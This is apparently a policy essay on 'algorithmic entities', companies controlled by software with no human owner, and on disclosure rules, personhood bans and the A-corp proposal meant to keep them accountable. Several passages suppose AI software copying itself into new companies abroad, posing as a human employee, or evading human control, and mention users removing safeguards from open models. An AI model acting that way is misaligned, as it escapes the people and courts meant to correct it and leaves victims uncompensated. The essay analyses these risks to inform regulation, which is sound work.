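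German law offers a partial substitute. If shareholders of a GmbH deliberately or through gross negligence let someone who is ineligible to be a director run the company, they must compensate it for the resulting damage. A court would have to decide whether software counts as "someone". The rule would also achieve little against two companies that own each other, because they have no human shareholders to pay.

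### Can governments tell who controls a company?

To enforce a ban, a government would have to know which companies have no human in control. The obvious way to find out is to ask each company for its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. An algorithmic entity would then have to admit it has none or falsely name someone. When LoPucki wrote, probably no American state asked companies for this information.

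Private firms that set up companies for clients were supposed to check their clients' identities, and a group led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman tested whether they did. The researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 of these firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for a government-issued photo document, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. American firms had the lowest rate of compliance in the world.

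What a firm says by email may differ from what it does once it is paid. In an earlier, smaller study, Sharman went further and obtained two companies. Of the 45 firms that gave him valid replies, 17 were willing to form a company without certified proof of identity. The experiments are well over a decade old, so they describe the system LoPucki was criticising better than the present one. They also measured anonymity, which is a wider problem than control by AI, since almost all anonymous companies have humans behind them.

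### The rise and fall of American disclosure

LoPucki expected no help from Congress. Bills to require disclosure had been pending for nearly a decade, and he cited an estimate that the 2016 version had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress did eventually enact a disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act, on 1 January 2021.

The Act also avoided the problem of charter competition. The 2017 bill that LoPucki discussed would have had the states collect the information. The Act instead created a single database at the US Treasury, so no state could attract customers by asking fewer questions. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to the lawyers Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

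Courts issued nationwide injunctions against the beneficial ownership reporting rule in late 2024 and early 2025, and in March 2025 the U.S. Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. That left about 20,000 foreign companies, or one in every 1,600 of those originally covered. In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information that Americans had already supplied, according to its announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

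The Constitution was not the obstacle, since a federal appeals court rejected challenges to the Act in December 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). The Supreme Court later declined to hear two more, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

A court could still overturn the exemption. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn it and to stop the deletion. They argue that the Treasury had no authority to exempt nearly every company Congress meant to cover. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the share at 99.9 per cent. The exemption remains in force while the case continues, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial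 Ownership Reporting Rule*.

For now, an American LLC run by software does not have to report any owners to the Treasury. A foreign company that registers to do business in an American state must still report any beneficial owners who are not Americans. Banks must also still ask many companies who owns them when those companies open accounts, although Bisanz and colleagues note that the Treasury must revise that rule too.

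LoPucki was therefore wrong about Congress but nearly right about where the United States would end up. It is less clear whether he was right about the cause. The Treasury justified the exemption as a way to cut red tape for small businesses. Opponents of the earlier bills had also complained about cost, though LoPucki suspected that they were really protecting buyers who wanted secrecy. But all 20 of the states now suing sell charters themselves, so charter fees evidently do not decide every state's position.

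### Disclosure in Britain and the European Union

Britain sells a great many company registrations, but it has become stricter. Since 18 November 2025, it has required people with significant control (those who own or control a company) and new directors to verify their identity. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) lists the main tests for significant control, including holding more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes and having the power to appoint or remove directors.

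Existing companies had a year to comply. By November 2026 about 90 per cent of live companies had done so, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The government had announced the first prosecutions two months earlier, in the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

The law firm Marks & Clerk points out that the checks also cover directors of overseas companies registered in the UK. This weakens LoPucki's third principle, because the UK is applying its own identity rule to companies that other governments created. Any country whose market companies want to enter could do the same.

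Verification shows that a director exists, but not that the director decides anything. British law also lets a company declare that it has no person with significant control, since many companies with scattered shareholders have none. But an algorithmic entity in Britain would still need an identifiable human director, whom investigators could question.

The European Union began requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners under a 2015 directive. In November 2022 its Court of Justice struck down public access to the ownership registers on privacy grounds, but the authorities kept their access. Under newer rules, journalists and others with a legitimate interest can apply for access. From July 2027 one regulation will define beneficial ownership for all member states, which will make it harder for them to undercut one another.

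### Laws for companies run by code

Some American states have meanwhile invited companies that run on software. In 1986, before the technology for this existed, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company called Personless Corporation that buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and lets computers manage it. He argued that its legal status would hardly change. Reyes thinks blockchains and machine learning now make something close to it possible.

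By mid-2025 Vermont, Wyoming, Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire had passed statutes for companies governed through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Members typically vote with digital tokens, and programs called smart contracts carry out the result. Wyoming and Tennessee treat these companies as a kind of LLC, while Utah and New Hampshire created separate forms.

This is the best evidence for LoPucki's view that some government will always offer what the others won't. Software can hold a token as easily as a person can. Tennessee lets a "person" form one of these companies, and the state's general definition of a person includes companies. One such company could therefore apparently form another.

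The legislatures had groups of human investors in mind, however, and Wyoming requires that the smart contracts can be updated. That fits badly with LoPucki's definition, which requires that no human be able to modify the software. An initiator would also gain little from these statutes, because an ordinary LLC can already agree to follow a program's decisions, and by registering under one of them the initiator would disclose to the state that code is involved.

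## What remedies have been proposed, and would they work?

LoPucki thought it would take four legal changes to prevent algorithmic entities or bring them under control:

1. Regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers have installed them.
2. Ban software from controlling legal entities.
3. Make every entity reveal its beneficial owners.
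4. Automate international cooperation so that investigators can trace money across borders in real time. Governments would have to amend treaties to do this.

LoPucki doubted that governments would act in time. Limits on programming could weaken automated weapons and slow AI research, so he expected supporters of either to object. Requiring companies to disclose their owners would expose money launderers and corrupt officials as well as software, and privacy advocates opposed it too. Even if a disclosure law passed, governments would have to check each identity document with the authority that issued it, then judge whether the named person could plausibly be the owner.

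American companies also have constitutional rights that could hinder these remedies. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend money to influence elections. LoPucki feared that profitable algorithmic entities would use this right to fight new controls and hide their spending behind layers of other companies. States may not obstruct interstate commerce or deny companies the equal protection of their laws, and Delaware's supreme court has held that the Constitution requires states to follow the internal affairs doctrine.

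That last ruling makes it hard for a state to impose its own rules on companies from elsewhere. The other rights matter less. A state that required a human owner for every company it charters would not restrict anyone's speech, and the limits on obstructing interstate commerce apply to the states, not to Congress.

LoPucki concluded that effective reform required governments to stop competing to sell charters, but he thought ending that competition would be so disruptive that it was "almost impossible".

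This is too pessimistic about his first change, because rules for AI developers don't depend on where a company registers. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that a model evades human control (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026). Such rules are less effective for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards. *How to Count AIs*, the same paper, cites a version of OpenAI's open model from which users have removed most of them.

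The proposed ban on control by software remains untried. No jurisdiction has passed a law aimed specifically at the formation of algorithmic entities, according to Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026).

### Could legislatures just amend the LLC acts?

Bayern was much more relaxed. If legislatures disliked companies like these, he wrote, "they can easily amend the LLC acts to prevent it". In the meantime he wanted to allow experiments, because he thought direct regulation by statute was too slow and refusing to recognise such companies was too restrictive.

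LoPucki complained that Bayern never explained what the amendment would say, but it is fairly easy to draft. A legislature could cover both memberless LLCs and cross-owned pairs by requiring every LLC's chain of ownership to end in at least one living human with the power to replace the software. Even if that person were a nominee who never used the power, prosecutors would have someone to pressure.

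LoPucki also objects that a determined founder would register elsewhere, which is harder to answer. The state would have to apply the same rule to outside companies, as Britain does with its identity checks, and an American state that tried this could face the constitutional problem with the internal affairs doctrine.

The case for experiments has a different weakness. People learn from an experiment when they can stop it and change something, as Anthropic did between the two phases of Project Vend. The initiator of an algorithmic entity has given up that ability. By studying companies that humans can still switch off, researchers can learn nearly everything Bayern wanted to know.

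### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

American legislatures have taken up the related question of AI personhood. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had passed or introduced laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, does not seem to have had company law in mind. He said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people who were trying to marry AI companions, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

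Idaho's statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, provides that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". It does not revoke the status of any business entity that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

The statute's wording doesn't cover Bayern's arrangement, in which the LLC is the legal person and the software only directs it. A lawyer could argue that an LLC that obeys software gives the software personhood in substance, but the same argument would threaten ordinary companies that let software set prices or approve loans. The date in the statute might raise questions about LLCs formed later, but an LLC is not on the list of things that cannot be persons, so a new one doesn't need the exception.

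Utah's law, which stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, leaves the same gap. So does North Dakota's, which excludes AI from the general definition of a person but keeps organisations in it. A Tennessee bill that would exclude AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" was awaiting the governor's signature in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Companies are not natural persons, so the bill would matter only where the law already requires a human, for example as a director.

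The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closer. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from legal personhood and, according to Boise State Public Radio (2026), stop them from owning property or serving as corporate officers or managers. The property rule would not affect Bayern's software, which owns nothing, but the rule about managers might. A court could decide that software making all of an LLC's decisions is its manager, whatever the operating agreement calls it. The founder of two LLCs that own each other would reply that the manager is the other LLC. The founder could also avoid the argument by registering outside Ohio. The bill was still pending in June.

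A Kentucky proposal may be more useful. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that it would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability. The liability provision deals with the human who launched the software, so it addresses LoPucki's fear that initiators would give up control to escape prosecution.

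### Should software be a legal person in its own right?

Some proposals would give AI its own legal status rather than a company's. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

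In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but that none should for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman thinks companies are different because people can trace a company's decisions to its managers and shareholders. He would instead require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security to cover potential harms.

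The contrast with companies does not hold for an algorithmic entity, which has no such people to find. This strengthens his objection, because such an entity can leave victims in the same position as the car with no money.

Lawrence Solum, who wrote a pioneering article on the subject three decades ago, sees fewer difficulties. He told Boise State Public Radio that the law could recognise AI systems tomorrow as limited-purpose persons that own shares, write cheques and appear in court. He would not hold today's models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities of a moral being.

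The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected to the company route. In *Human Indignity* (2018), he pointed out that it doesn't require intelligent software. A company run by a trivial program could have more rights than people in countries that restrict free speech, which he considered an affront to human dignity. He also worried that software more capable than people could use a company's rights to gain power over them. This safety objection is the better one, because companies with human managers already have rights that many people lack, so the indignity doesn't depend on who runs the company.

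Carla Reyes's *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* proposes examining the whole system around a piece of software, including the people who build and use it, before settling its legal status. A blockchain company with thousands of voting members could then get different rules from a program that nobody controls. This is sensible, but a regulator would first have to find out what kind of company it was dealing with.

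In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard compared keeping AI as property, giving it the fictional personhood of a company, and giving it a legal identity like a human's, with basic rights that governments cannot withdraw. They thought property status was adequate for the systems of 2025, but tentatively preferred legal identity for some advanced future systems, because fictional personhood would solve some inconsistencies in the law and create others. Legal identity would let software act openly instead of through a company, but it could make dangerous software harder to stop, because a right to life or to due process would limit a court's power to shut it down.

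### Companies that AI runs and humans own

Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Brensing cites, call a system whose owner has disappeared an "orphan AI". An algorithmic entity is deliberately set up without an owner. Brensing would prevent this by putting the AI in an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The holding company would bear the ultimate liability and could undo the arrangement. A pilot with EU limited companies is under development.

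Brensing presents the plan as a middle path between Bayern and LoPucki. Under it, someone can still replace the software. But holding companies normally have limited liability too, so victims gain little if the holding company has as few assets as the company it owns.

Arbel and colleagues propose a more detailed design, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp. Identifiable humans own an A-corp and can wind it up, so it is not an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense.

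Under the A-corp proposal, a human would register the company, disclose who owns it and give an AI manager a cryptographic key. The law would treat any action signed with the key as the company's own and ignore any action without a valid signature. The manager could issue more limited keys, called tokens, to other AI systems. One token might let a copy of the model inspect network settings without changing them, while another might allow purchases of up to $100. Banks and suppliers could check a signature against a public registry almost instantly. After an accident, investigators could trace the tokens back to the company and its owners.

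The A-corp deals with what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, which means connecting an AI's action to a responsible human. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but a court could take more from owners who had underfunded the company, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

"Thick" identity means working out which AI systems act together as one agent, so that a penalty affects the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, a court has to punish both. Copies of an AI model raise the same problem, and it is hard to tell which copies share a goal.

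Under the A-corp proposal, AI systems would decide among themselves which of them share control of a company. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and it would hold both through an A-corp. A manager that gave broad powers to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would share those powers only with systems it trusted. Companies that chose badly would run out of money and close. The remaining companies should each behave like a single agent with something to lose, and so respond to fines and damages.

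Fines and damages, like the seizure of assets, have little effect on a company that owns little. If a company holds $50,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million loss, removing that risk is worth up to $100,000 to the potential victims (0.01 × $10 million) but only $500 to the company (0.01 × $50,000), plus 1 per cent of whatever it expected to earn later. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to avoid underfunded A-corps in important deals, but they acknowledge that a pedestrian hit by a vehicle has no such choice.

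The A-corp's proponents also accept that too few people would adopt it voluntarily. They argue that the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials, and might share liability if they didn't.

Their answer to LoPucki's point about lax jurisdictions is to enforce the rules at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and to computing. This works well against charter competition, because a foreign charter does little for a company that American banks and cloud providers refuse to serve. It is less effective against a company that has its own machines. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

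LoPucki's problem of detection also remains. Because humans who act for themselves would not need the new credentials, a malicious initiator could put software in charge of an ordinary LLC and have it pose as a human employee online. A supplier would then have no reason to ask for an A-corp's signature. The initiator would be breaking the law, which is an improvement on the present position, but the law could not be enforced unless someone discovered the deception.

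Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI agents as legal objects, tying each one to an identified legal person, and providing a way to revoke its authority. But a company is also a legal person, so unless the registry required a human, an agent could be tied to one of two companies that own each other.

### Who would pay for a $10 million loss?

Suppose a solar farm hires a company to inspect its panels with drones. Software using a downloaded AI model runs the company, which is one of two companies that own each other. One drone crashes and starts a fire that destroys $10 million worth of neighbouring homes, but the company has only $50,000.

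Under present law the neighbours can recover at most half a cent per dollar from the company. They could sue an initiator for negligence if they could find one. The solar farm would probably owe nothing, because customers are not usually liable for accidents that an independent contractor causes. The company would still owe the debt if it converted into a foreign company, but the software could copy itself into a new company abroad and abandon the old one.

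The table assumes that each remedy was in force before the fire.

| Remedy | Who pays? | Who can stop the company? | Does moving defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of AI developers | The company, up to $50,000, and perhaps a developer that broke the rules | Nobody new, once the model is on private machines | No, but a modified model might |
| Ban on control by software | The company, up to $50,000 | The government that registered it | Yes |
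| Disclosure of beneficial owners | The company, up to $50,000 | Nobody new, though a missing or false name may alert investigators | Yes, unless foreign companies must disclose too |
| Real-time tracing of money | The company, up to $50,000, even if it sends the money away | Courts and banks that can freeze its accounts | Only if the other country refuses to cooperate |
| Law denying AI personhood | The company, up to $50,000 | Nobody new | It doesn't need to, because the law never applied |
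| Human-controlled holding company | The company, then the holding company | The people in charge of the holding company | Yes, if the structure is voluntary |
| Compulsory A-corp | The company, then possibly its owners or a customer that failed to check | Its owners, the courts, and banks or cloud providers that refuse to serve it | No, if it needs a market that enforces the rule |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | A regulator, if the insurer cancels the policy | No, if local customers must ask for proof of cover |

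LoPucki's four changes would make the company easier to find or stop, but they would do almost nothing to cover the missing $9.95 million. That money has to come from an owner, a customer or an insurer who can afford it. The financial security Chesterman calls for would therefore help the neighbours more than a ban, even though he was not writing about this problem. An insurer would also want to know who could ground the drones before selling the company a policy, so it would ask some questions that company registries don't.

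The software could still skip the insurance and offer a lower price, so the rule would need to make the solar farm share the liability if it hired a company without checking that the company was insured. Unlike the software, the solar farm has land and managers in the country and cannot copy itself abroad.
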